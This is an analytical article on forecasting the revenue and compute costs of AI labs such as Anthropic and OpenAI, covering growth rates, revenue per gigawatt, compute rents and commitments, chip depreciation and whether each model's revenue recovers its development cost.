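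The arithmetic doesn't support that much confidence. Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by an average of about 15% a quarter from its third-quarter level to reach $195 billion in 2028. Quarterly growth could therefore fall by two-thirds from 47% and still be enough, provided it then stopped falling. If it instead fell by two-thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at about $85 billion a year. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or 23% in three months. By those estimates, growth was slowing towards the required 15% but was still above it.

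Some optimists have been equally hasty. The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic was probably on track because its July run-rate was already a third of its 2028 projection. That is weak evidence when the company's growth rate has just fallen so sharply. Anthropic itself expects its growth rate "to decline over time", according to the prospectus passages that Kahn quotes.

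### Building up from customers, prices and products

A forecaster can also divide revenue into its sources, project each one and add them up:

**Revenue = (subscribers × yearly fee) + (usage customers × tokens per customer × price per token) + advertising and other income**

Anthropic's filings contain enough data for a rough revenue projection. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based sales brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions $6.9 billion. An individual subscription costs $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on how much use it allows. Usage-based customers pay $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Anthropic's cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, and five times as much for Fable 5.1.

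In the year to September, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic. They spent $26.1 billion in total, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers spent about $230 each. If large customers still provide 74% of revenue in 2028, they must spend about $144 billion for Anthropic to meet its target for that year. Anthropic would need about 66,000 large customers at the current average, or its present ones would have to spend 5.5 times as much.

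Recent growth makes a combination of the two conceivable. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million in the year to September. Rolfes reports more than 1,000 for April, but based on annualised spending, which makes the threshold easier for a fast-growing customer to pass. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, after subtracting those who left. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so older customers' growing use probably explains most of the increase. Much of that came from companies moving from trials to regular use, which each company can do only once.

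The same exercise is cruder for OpenAI, which publishes less. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, so a $50 billion run-rate is about $50 a year per user, including what businesses pay. Revenue of $350 billion a year would require $350 per user with a billion users, or $175 with two billion.

*OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, examined what OpenAI would have to sell to reach a revenue run-rate of $100 billion by mid-2027, as in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. It projected consumer revenue rising from $3.8 billion to $14.5 billion and enterprise revenue from $2.3 billion to $17.4 billion, for a total of about $32 billion. The other two-thirds of the $100 billion would have to come from agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, which brought in little money at the time.

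The main advantage of building up from products is that it exposes assumptions like that one, which a growth curve would have hidden. The drawback is that the forecaster has to guess at products that barely exist. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, launched in February 2025 and had passed a $2.5 billion run-rate a year later. FutureSearch (2025) made its own central forecast of $39 billion for OpenAI by mid-2027, with an 80% range of $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI passed the central figure by August 2026.

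Advertising is the newest line in OpenAI's revenue build-up. The company was only testing advertisements in February 2026, and by early December it put their annualised revenue at $3 billion, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean report on a Wall Street Journal story. In *The $284 Billion Mirage*, de Boer describes criticism from the technology writer Ranjan Roy, who called OpenAI's 2030 forecast impossible and contrasted the company with Amazon, whose profitable advertising and cloud businesses support its low-margin shop. OpenAI's new advertising business partly answers Roy, but it supplies only 6% of the run-rate. To supply a tenth of the $350 billion, it would have to grow almost twelvefold in four years, faster than the growth OpenAI projects for the company as a whole.

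### Multiplying capacity by revenue per gigawatt

A lab can't sell more than its machines can process, and it orders those machines years in advance. Planned capacity therefore gives another estimate:

**Revenue = gigawatts in operation × revenue per gigawatt**

OpenAI's February forecast can be tested this way. The company told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. If a gigawatt costs $60 billion, a figure used here for illustration, that would buy 10 GW, and each gigawatt would have to earn $28 billion to produce the forecast $280 billion of revenue. OpenAI was earning about $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 10 GW would bring in $100 billion, little more than a third of the target.

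OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt of compute capacity has stayed near $10 billion. Its revenue run-rate was $2 billion on 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, and just over $20 billion on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Revenue and capacity each grew about tenfold in those two years.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates the up-front cost at $38 billion. At that price, $600 billion buys almost 16 GW, and each gigawatt has to earn about $18 billion.

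| | At $60 billion per GW | At $38 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that $600 billion buys | 10 GW | 15.8 GW |
| Revenue per GW needed for $280 billion | $28 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Revenue per GW needed for $350 billion | $35 billion | $22.2 billion |
| Revenue in 2030 at $10 billion per GW | $100 billion | $158 billion |

OpenAI's higher July target makes the test harder only if spending stays at $600 billion. 박 puts OpenAI's compute commitments to the end of the decade at about $750 billion. Spending and revenue are then both 25% higher, which brings the requirement back to $28 billion or $17.7 billion per gigawatt.

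Revenue per gigawatt may also have risen. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a newsletter analysis, divided the labs' April 2026 run-rates by their 2025 capacity and got about $12.6 billion for OpenAI and $21.4 billion for Anthropic. Both figures are too high because the labs had added capacity by April. Anthropic's is also less reliable because its revenue includes the cloud companies' share and its capacity is an estimate from OpenAI's investor memo. Even so, Anthropic's figure makes $18 billion per gigawatt seem achievable for a lab whose customers are mostly businesses.

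OpenAI shows less sign of getting there. If its capacity doubled during 2026, it had about 3.6 GW at the end of November and was earning about $14 billion per gigawatt. If capacity instead kept tripling every year, as it had since 2023, OpenAI had more than 5 GW and was earning a little over $9 billion per gigawatt, which is no improvement.

Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* cites a much higher estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, of $50–100 billion a year in metered-access revenue per gigawatt. But a lab doesn't sell metered access on every machine, because it needs a large share of them for research and, in OpenAI's case, for free ChatGPT users. Stock Alarm also assumes that a gigawatt costs $12 billion to build, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate, so its figures deserve little weight here.

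Dividing a spending plan by a construction cost gives only a rough estimate of capacity. OpenAI rents most of its compute, and its rent has to cover the owner's operating costs and profit as well as the building and chips. But much of the rent for a data centre that opens in 2029 falls due after 2030, so the same money may secure more capacity than the estimate suggests. Revenue per gigawatt can also change quickly, because newer chips process more tokens with the same power while the price of each token falls.

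The method is most useful for showing when a revenue target is inconsistent with a capacity plan, but it can't show that there will be enough customers. It also gives a ceiling for the industry, because the labs have so far grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects they can do this for only a few more years, after which their growth will depend on how fast total compute production rises. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

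### OpenAI's flat autumn

All these methods assume fairly smooth growth, but OpenAI's revenue abruptly stopped growing in the autumn of 2026, after rising by almost half in the previous quarter. After two flat months, its $50 billion run-rate was about 20% below the company's internal plan, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarises. That implies a plan of about $62 billion.

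The Journal's sources mainly blamed GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had just released. Some early testers disliked it, and one advised programmers to use Anthropic's Opus 5.5 instead. Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending, and 박 says this was true of both individuals and businesses. Forlini also mentions Google's Neon model, which has been gaining users, but it appeared in late November and can't have caused a plateau that began in October.

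The pause matters because OpenAI's next target, about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, is close. If its run-rate had been $62 billion at the end of December, OpenAI would have needed to grow by about 8% a month throughout the year to meet the target. Starting from $50 billion, it needs to grow by 11% a month, which would take its run-rate to about $175 billion by the end of 2027.

OpenAI replied that its enterprise run-rate had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new business in cybersecurity. The enterprise figure covers the quarter before the plateau.

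Anthropic's slowdown a few months earlier had a similar explanation. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter because users disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak that quarter, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth. If the explanations for both slowdowns are right, customers move their spending towards whichever lab has the better model at the time. Either slowdown could then be temporary, but the labs couldn't count on keeping the customers they win.

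### Prices, switching and contracts

Competition has pushed prices down, but the effect on Anthropic's revenue has been small so far. Without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts, its third-quarter revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Price cuts therefore explain only about 5 points of the 97-point fall in its quarterly growth rate, and most of the fall must have come from usage growing more slowly.

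That could change, because the price cuts are large. Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $4 and $20, a 20% cut, so customers have to use 25% more tokens for revenue to stay the same. Rolfes expects them to, and cites July data from Vercel, which hosts websites and sells developers access to AI models. The average price per token fell by 13.6% and the number of tokens rose by 59%, so spending rose by 37%. This is good evidence that customers were using much more AI, but one month of data from one reseller isn't enough to separate the effect of lower prices from growth that would have happened anyway.

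Businesses can switch between labs quite easily. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Switching has often favoured Anthropic. In data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

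Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share fell to 21% in the third quarter because revenue from other customers was growing faster. Anthropic estimated that another 5–7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Fully enforcing those rules would have cost it around $2 billion over the nine months, more than three times the effect of the price cuts.

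Long contracts would make all this revenue safer, and Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. Contracted revenue that it had yet to earn rose 28%, from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, while quarterly revenue rose 47%. The September total is less than three months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long-term contracts and reports that some organisations have already reduced their use because of the cost. Axios relays a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and hard to believe, since that sum would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue in May, but smaller unexpected bills would explain buyers' caution.

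The most radical objection is that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use, have caught up with the best closed models and turned them into a commodity. Grogan (2026) made this argument in March in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. A central piece of evidence was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's o1 in early 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. If Grogan were right, the labs should have been losing customers or the ability to charge for their models, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026.

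A more modest version of the argument has held up better. Open models give large customers an alternative for routine work, which limits what a lab can charge for it even when the customer stays. Cursor, which sells a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open one from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Cloud companies in the United States now host Moonshot's newer models for customers who don't want their data to leave the country. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

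### Whether compute or demand limits sales

The labs usually answer these objections by saying they could sell more if they had more compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a "vertical wall of demand" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic provided better evidence by paying a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter, which a company with idle machines would have had no reason to do.

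If compute limits revenue, the capacity method should predict revenue fairly well, and growth should speed up as new data centres open. Anthropic's third quarter only partly fits this. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 78% while revenue rose 47%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Higher prices for short-term capacity account for some of the fall, and Anthropic may have used some of the new machines for research.

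For OpenAI in late 2026, multiplying planned gigawatts by past revenue per gigawatt probably gives a forecast that is too high, until a new model or product brings customer spending back up. OpenAI had told investors that it had far more compute than Anthropic. Reports of its autumn revenue shortfall attribute it to customers spending less than expected, and none mentions a lack of compute.

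## Projecting the cost of compute

Compute is the largest cost in a lab's accounts. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, out of total operating costs of about $17.5 billion. To project this cost, a forecaster starts with the capacity a lab plans to have and prices it as if the lab either owned or rented it:

**Owned: yearly cost = average gigawatts in operation × (annualised cost of buildings and equipment + running costs, per gigawatt)**

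**Rented: yearly cost = average gigawatts in operation × annual rent per gigawatt**

The calculation uses the average over the year because a data centre that opens in October adds only three months of cost.

### What a gigawatt costs its owner

Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre with 1 GW of servers, owned by one of the big cloud companies and filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. It costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. The model's totals imply that about $24 billion of the up-front cost goes on servers and networking, and the rest on buildings and electrical equipment.

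The up-front cost has to be spread over the years in which the equipment works, and the owner also wants a return on the money tied up in it. A *capital recovery factor* covers both. It is the fixed yearly payment, per dollar invested, that repays the investment over its life with a return:

**Capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

Here r is the yearly return and n is the working life in years. A 9% return over five and a half years gives a factor of about 0.24, which Epoch AI uses for servers and networking. Buildings last longer, so their factor is lower, at 0.13.

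| One gigawatt, $ billion | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking (× 0.24) | 24 | 5.8 |
| Buildings and electrical equipment (× 0.13) | 14 | 1.8 |
| Electricity | – | 0.6 |
| Other running costs | – | 0.3 |
| Total | 38 | 8.5 |

The electricity figure assumes that cooling and other overheads raise the site's demand from 1 GW to 1.14 GW, and that the site runs at 71% of that on average. Over a year it uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $0.59 billion at 8.34 cents each. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the site's total yearly cost by only 7%. The life of the servers matters much more, since the total is about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

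Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because some count only the power that reaches the servers and others count the whole site's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The largest site in Epoch AI's database, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. The broker Bernstein's breakdown, relayed in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, also implies a little over $30 billion. Applying the wrong one of Epoch AI's two figures to a 10 GW plan would put a forecast off by $140 billion.

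### What a gigawatt costs to rent

Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, the second formula usually applies, but both the price and the capacity are public for few contracts. One exception is OpenAI's deal with the cloud company Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that it was worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, or about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year.

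OpenAI's 2026 budget implies a similar figure. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year. If its capacity triples from 1.9 GW to 5.7 GW, it will average about 3.8 GW over the year, at a cost of $13.2 billion per gigawatt. The match is partly luck, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much capacity it has added.

The rent is about $5 billion a year above Epoch AI's estimate of the owner's cost. Some of the difference is the landlord's profit. Landlords may also borrow at higher rates than the large cloud companies in Epoch AI's model, or expect their chips to wear out or become obsolete sooner. A rent of $13 billion would cover the owner's costs even if the servers lasted only three years.

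Multiplying a lab's planned capacity by the annual rent per gigawatt gives a forecast of its compute spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a forecast that OpenAI's capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If its capacity grows steadily from 5 GW to 11 GW during that year, it will average 8 GW and pay about $106 billion in rent. Buying the extra 6 GW instead would cost $228 billion, most of it due before the machines generate any revenue.

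The cost per gigawatt is harder to estimate from contracts that cover several sites. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* reports that the deal began with more than 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and later grew to include Colossus II. Dividing $15 billion by 300 megawatts gives $50 billion per gigawatt a year, which is far too high because the 300 megawatts exclude the capacity Anthropic rents at Colossus II.

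### Dividing compute between inference and R&D

Labs rarely publish how they split their compute between R&D and inference, so forecasters estimate it. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI treated the $4.1 billion the company reportedly spent on training models as R&D compute, and derived $2.7 billion for inference from the company's reported gross margin. This puts R&D at about 60% of compute. Both figures could be somewhat wrong, since "training" may not have included every experiment and the cost of serving customers may have included more than inference.

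Estimating R&D compute from the models a lab releases would be a worse mistake, because most of that compute goes to experiments, abandoned attempts and smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the final runs of the Chinese lab MiniMax, excluding its video models, took about 12% of its R&D compute, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. OpenAI's share is similar. At 12%, a $1 billion final run would imply about $7 billion of other R&D compute.

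The split of compute between inference and work on new models affects how a lab's costs respond to a change in sales, though it doesn't affect this year's loss. Suppose two forecasters agree that a lab will earn $120 billion and spend $100 billion on compute. One thinks 40% of the compute is inference and the other thinks 60%, so they calculate gross margins of 67% and 50%. If sales then grow by a quarter with no gain in efficiency, the first expects inference to cost $10 billion more and the second expects $15 billion more. The first also thinks the lab could save $60 billion by giving up on new models, while the second thinks it could save $40 billion.

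That saving may take years to arrive. Labs can use many of the same machines for both purposes, so a lab with fewer customers than it expected can give the spare machines to its researchers but must still pay rent on them. Once a lab has signed long contracts, its total compute cost for the next year or two is largely settled, and the split mostly describes how it uses that compute.

### How fast compute spending is growing

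Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), which Epoch AI published in November. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Those two points alone, about three years apart, imply growth of 4.2 times a year. The estimate for OpenAI fits the company's plan to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

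These growth rates are for dollars spent, not computing power. Half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went on short-term compute, at a higher price than it normally pays. This has little effect on the growth rate over three years. Even if the short-term compute cost 50% more than usual, repricing it at normal rates would only lower the growth rate to about 4.0.

For the next two or three years, a lab's contracts are a better guide to its compute costs than its past trend, which is riskier to extend. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, extrapolated several of the labs' inputs and found that Anthropic would have 9.4 million employees in 2033, more than the entire American technology industry. It also describes OpenAI's own 2025 projections, in which R&D compute, inference and revenue all grow much more slowly than before.

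### What Anthropic has committed to pay

The $895.4 billion total for commitments in Anthropic's amended prospectus includes deals signed after the end of September and leases that have not started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the breakdown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives slightly higher figures from a second amendment on 10 November.

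| Anthropic's commitments, $ billion | 2 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Due in the year to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| Total through 2030 | 447.5 | 451.6 |
| Remainder, nearly all 2031–2045 | 447.9 | 449.3 |
| Total | 895.4 | 900.9 |

Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion under arrangements that set no fixed dollar amount. These payments bring the total to just over $1 trillion.

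It is harder to work out how much of this Anthropic must pay whatever happens. Some of the long-term contracts are *take-or-pay*, which means the buyer owes the money even if it doesn't use the machines. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in deals with termination rights or unmet conditions, so at most $681.6 billion, or 76%, could be firm. In a smaller count of seven contracts, Tully found that 70% was non-cancellable, so a forecaster could reasonably treat about three-quarters as fixed.

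Many of the conditions depend on the supplier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda disappears if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site. Another supplier, Nscale, only has to make its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If such a deal falls through, Anthropic saves the money but loses the capacity. Its near-term payments would also fall little, because the conditional deals account for only $4.3 billion of what is due by September 2027.

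Totals from different dates are not comparable. In September 2026, the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relayed The Information's figure of $517 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added up two groups of contracts in the October prospectus and got $542–567 billion. The November total is much higher, partly because it covers more kinds of agreement. Some of the increase is new spending. For example, Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

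A contract's headline value can far exceed the firm obligation, as the first SpaceX contract shows. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up payments of $1.25 billion a month to May 2029. But according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either party can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Three months of payments come to $3.75 billion, a twelfth of the headline figure.

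Anthropic has since signed more deals with SpaceX, and Forlini puts the possible total at $120.5 billion through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors count two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is delivered. That is nearly the rate at which Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 on the first agreement or March on the second. After those dates, a forecaster should treat the payments as optional and the capacity as something SpaceX can withdraw.

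Epoch AI's growth trend can also be tested against Anthropic's contracts. If compute spending kept growing fourfold, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion in the year to September 2027. Its commitments for that year are $70.7 billion, enough for spending to grow about 2.4 times. To stay on the trend, Anthropic would probably have to find another $30 billion of compute, much of it at short notice. The comparison is rough because payments and accounting costs don't fall in exactly the same months.

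### OpenAI's four totals

Four figures for OpenAI's compute are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Date | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Autumn 2025 | About eight years | Commitments for about 30 GW |
| $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | Target for compute spending |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | 2026–2030 | Projected spending on compute and infrastructure |
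| $750 billion | Autumn 2026 | To the end of the decade | Compute commitments |

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the total cost of owning about 30 GW over the years at $1.4 trillion. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the estimates of capital cost per gigawatt of server power. Some of the deals included in the total were still letters of intent.

Much of the fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion comes from stopping the count in 2030 rather than from cutting planned spending. If OpenAI had spread the $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years, it would have spent $875 billion in the first five. Its spending was going to rise over time, so the five-year total would have been smaller, perhaps not far from $600 billion.

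Stan (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's forecast for compute spending rose 43% in five months, from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. Stan notes that the July figure also covers "infrastructure", which the February one may not have. But OpenAI had also raised its 2030 revenue target by 25% in the meantime, so it probably did plan to buy more compute.

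Parekh and the Korean report on the Wall Street Journal's story both give the $750 billion figure, which refers to commitments. If it covers the same years and kinds of spending as the July projection, OpenAI had already contracted for about 88% of what it planned to spend. That would leave it much less room to cut back than the word "projected" suggests. OpenAI hasn't published the terms of its contracts, so outsiders can't work out how much of the $750 billion it could cancel.

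Of the four figures, $856 billion is the most useful for a yearly forecast because its period is clear. Subtracting $50 billion for 2026 leaves $806 billion for the next four years, so spending would have to grow by about 64% a year on average. If spending kept tripling each year, as it has recently, OpenAI would use up the whole $856 billion early in 2029, so its plan implies a sharp slowdown in growth.

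### Why short-term compute cut Anthropic's margin

Anthropic entered 2026 short of compute. By April it was metering its customers' tokens more strictly on weekdays between 8am and 2pm Eastern time, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). The shortage resulted partly from how the company plans. Amodei said in December 2025 that it prepares for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. If those forecasts are well calibrated, demand will exceed the plan about nine times in ten, and Anthropic will then have to turn customers away or rent machines at short notice.

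Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's compute costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity ordered in advance. The ratio then rose in the third quarter, reversing part of the decline.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Compute, $ billion | Compute per dollar of revenue |
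|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | about 3.4 | about 72 cents |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48 cents |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58 cents |

Anthropic blames the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it took in the third quarter for the fall in its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15%. It hasn't disclosed the premium it paid for that compute, but a premium of 18% would be enough to explain the fall. Keeping the margin at 19% would have taken about $760 million more profit, which Anthropic would have had if the same compute had cost $4.24 billion instead of $5.0 billion.

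The rise in compute cost per dollar of revenue is a stricter test. That rise was ten cents, or $1.7 billion in total, and a premium would have to be about 52% to account for all of it. Anthropic's phrase "significantly more" could describe a premium of either 18% or 52%. If the premium was nearer 18%, most of the rise came from Anthropic using more machines per dollar of sales, and cheaper contracts won't reverse that part.

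SpaceX was probably the main supplier of the short-term compute. Its accounts show $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed that this revenue was for the short-term compute.

Anthropic expects to replace this capacity through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases dedicated data centres that its partners build and manage. It secures the site and the power early and delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This lets the company reserve sites, which are slow to build but can outlast several generations of chips, without guessing years ahead which chips it will want or how many. One building lease, for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, lasts twenty years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.

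Forlini reports that the programme's five-year equipment leases total $125.2 billion, or about $25 billion a year once all of them have started. This excludes interest, so the full cost will be higher. Replacing short-term compute that costs $20 billion a year would save Anthropic about $3 billion a year at the 18% premium and $7 billion at the 52% premium. The saving depends on the new sites opening on time, because until they open Anthropic has to keep paying for the expensive short-term capacity or do without it.

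### How long chips keep their value

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip instead of recording it all at once. Accountants call this *depreciation*. The servers and networking in a 1 GW data centre cost about $24 billion, which adds $8 billion a year to costs if spread over three years, or $4 billion a year over six. The cash spent is the same, but assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years.

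In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies on X of exploiting this by stretching the assumed lives of equipment with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A fall in rental prices partly supported his claim. Renting an Nvidia H100 cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and about $2 by late 2024.

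Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them that long, and that A100s, which it launched in 2020, were still busy. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, offered better evidence. Its chief executive said that when the contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being worth much, just as airlines keep old planes for the holiday rush. He was right that use alone proves little about a chip's value, but CoreWeave's example was about the price a customer agreed to pay.

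Other forecasters fall between the two sides. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) cites a McKinsey model that assumes companies replace AI chips every four years. Even companies that run many servers disagreed about how long they last. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

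The compute market in 2026 has so far gone against Burry. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices might be rising, though they should have fallen if the stock of chips was ageing rapidly. Anthropic then paid a premium for short-term capacity, some of it at Colossus 1, which opened in 2024 with H100s, a design Nvidia announced in 2022. The contract's price also covers newer machines, so it doesn't isolate what the old ones earn, but a lab with many suppliers was willing to pay for them.

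This evidence comes from a shortage, when even four-year-old chips can earn good rents. If supply caught up with demand, renters would prefer newer chips that process more tokens for the same electricity, and older ones could lose value quickly.

The dispute over chip life also affects labs that rent their chips, because a landlord who expects chips to have a short life will charge more. On Epoch AI's figures, a life of three years instead of seven adds about $6 billion per gigawatt to annual costs, or $60 billion for a lab with 10 GW. Long leases also shift the risk that chips lose value from the landlord to the lab. Under its five-year equipment leases, Anthropic will still be paying in 2031 for chips delivered in 2027. It will benefit from those leases if rents stay as high as they were in late 2026, and lose out if Burry's forecast comes true later than he expected.

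## Checking whether revenue covers the cost of serving and developing models

A lab can make money on every model it sells and still lose money every year. Dario Amodei described this pattern in a 2025 conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison, which *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) quotes. Amodei argued that each model earns back more than it cost to develop, but by then the lab is already paying for a successor that costs far more. Sam Altman has made a similar case for OpenAI. If they are right, a forecaster can treat the losses as a cost of growth that will end when development spending levels off.

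### A simple sequence of models

In Amodei's example, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. Each new model costs ten times as much as the last and earns twice its cost in the following year. The table adds a year in which training spending stops growing.

| $ billion | Revenue from last year's model | Training the next model | Company's result |
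|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 2026, if training spending stops growing | 20 | 10 | +10 |

Amodei's example leaves out inference, which decides whether the argument works. Including it gives:

**Profit per model = monthly revenue × months on sale × gross margin − development cost**

The $10 billion model brings in $20 billion a year in revenue, or about $1.7 billion a month. Its profit depends on how much of that is left after inference costs and how long customers keep buying the model.

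| Gross margin | Profit after 12 months on sale | Profit after 6 months | Months needed to recover $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no inference cost) | +$10 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 70% | +$4 billion | −$3 billion | 9 |
| 50% | 0 | −$5 billion | 12 |
| 30% | −$4 billion | −$7 billion | 20 |

At a 50% margin, the model only breaks even over a year, so levelling off training spending would end the company's losses without producing a profit. At 30%, the company would still lose $4 billion a year. In general, if a model's revenue is *k* times its training cost and its gross margin is *m*, the company breaks even only if the next model costs no more than *k* × *m* times as much as the last. With revenue of twice the training cost and a 70% margin, the company can increase its training budget by up to 40% a year without losing money, far less than the tenfold growth in the example.

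Amodei described two ways the growth in spending could end. Models could become so large that labs can't build bigger ones, leaving "a large, very profitable business". Or models could stop improving, and the lab would take a one-time loss on the last one. If the $10 billion model brought in no more than its predecessor's $2 billion a year, the lab would lose most of what it spent on it.

Dubach adds that an open-source model might match the lab's within six months, leaving the lab less time to sell its model. He also questions whether customers will keep paying twice the development cost as that cost rises from millions to billions. Both objections are about the numbers, which we can try to check using GPT-5.

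### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the argument on GPT-5 over the 127 days from its release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They counted everything OpenAI sold in that time, including older models, because its reported finances cover the whole company. They used statements by OpenAI and its staff, and reporting by The Information, CNBC and the Wall Street Journal.

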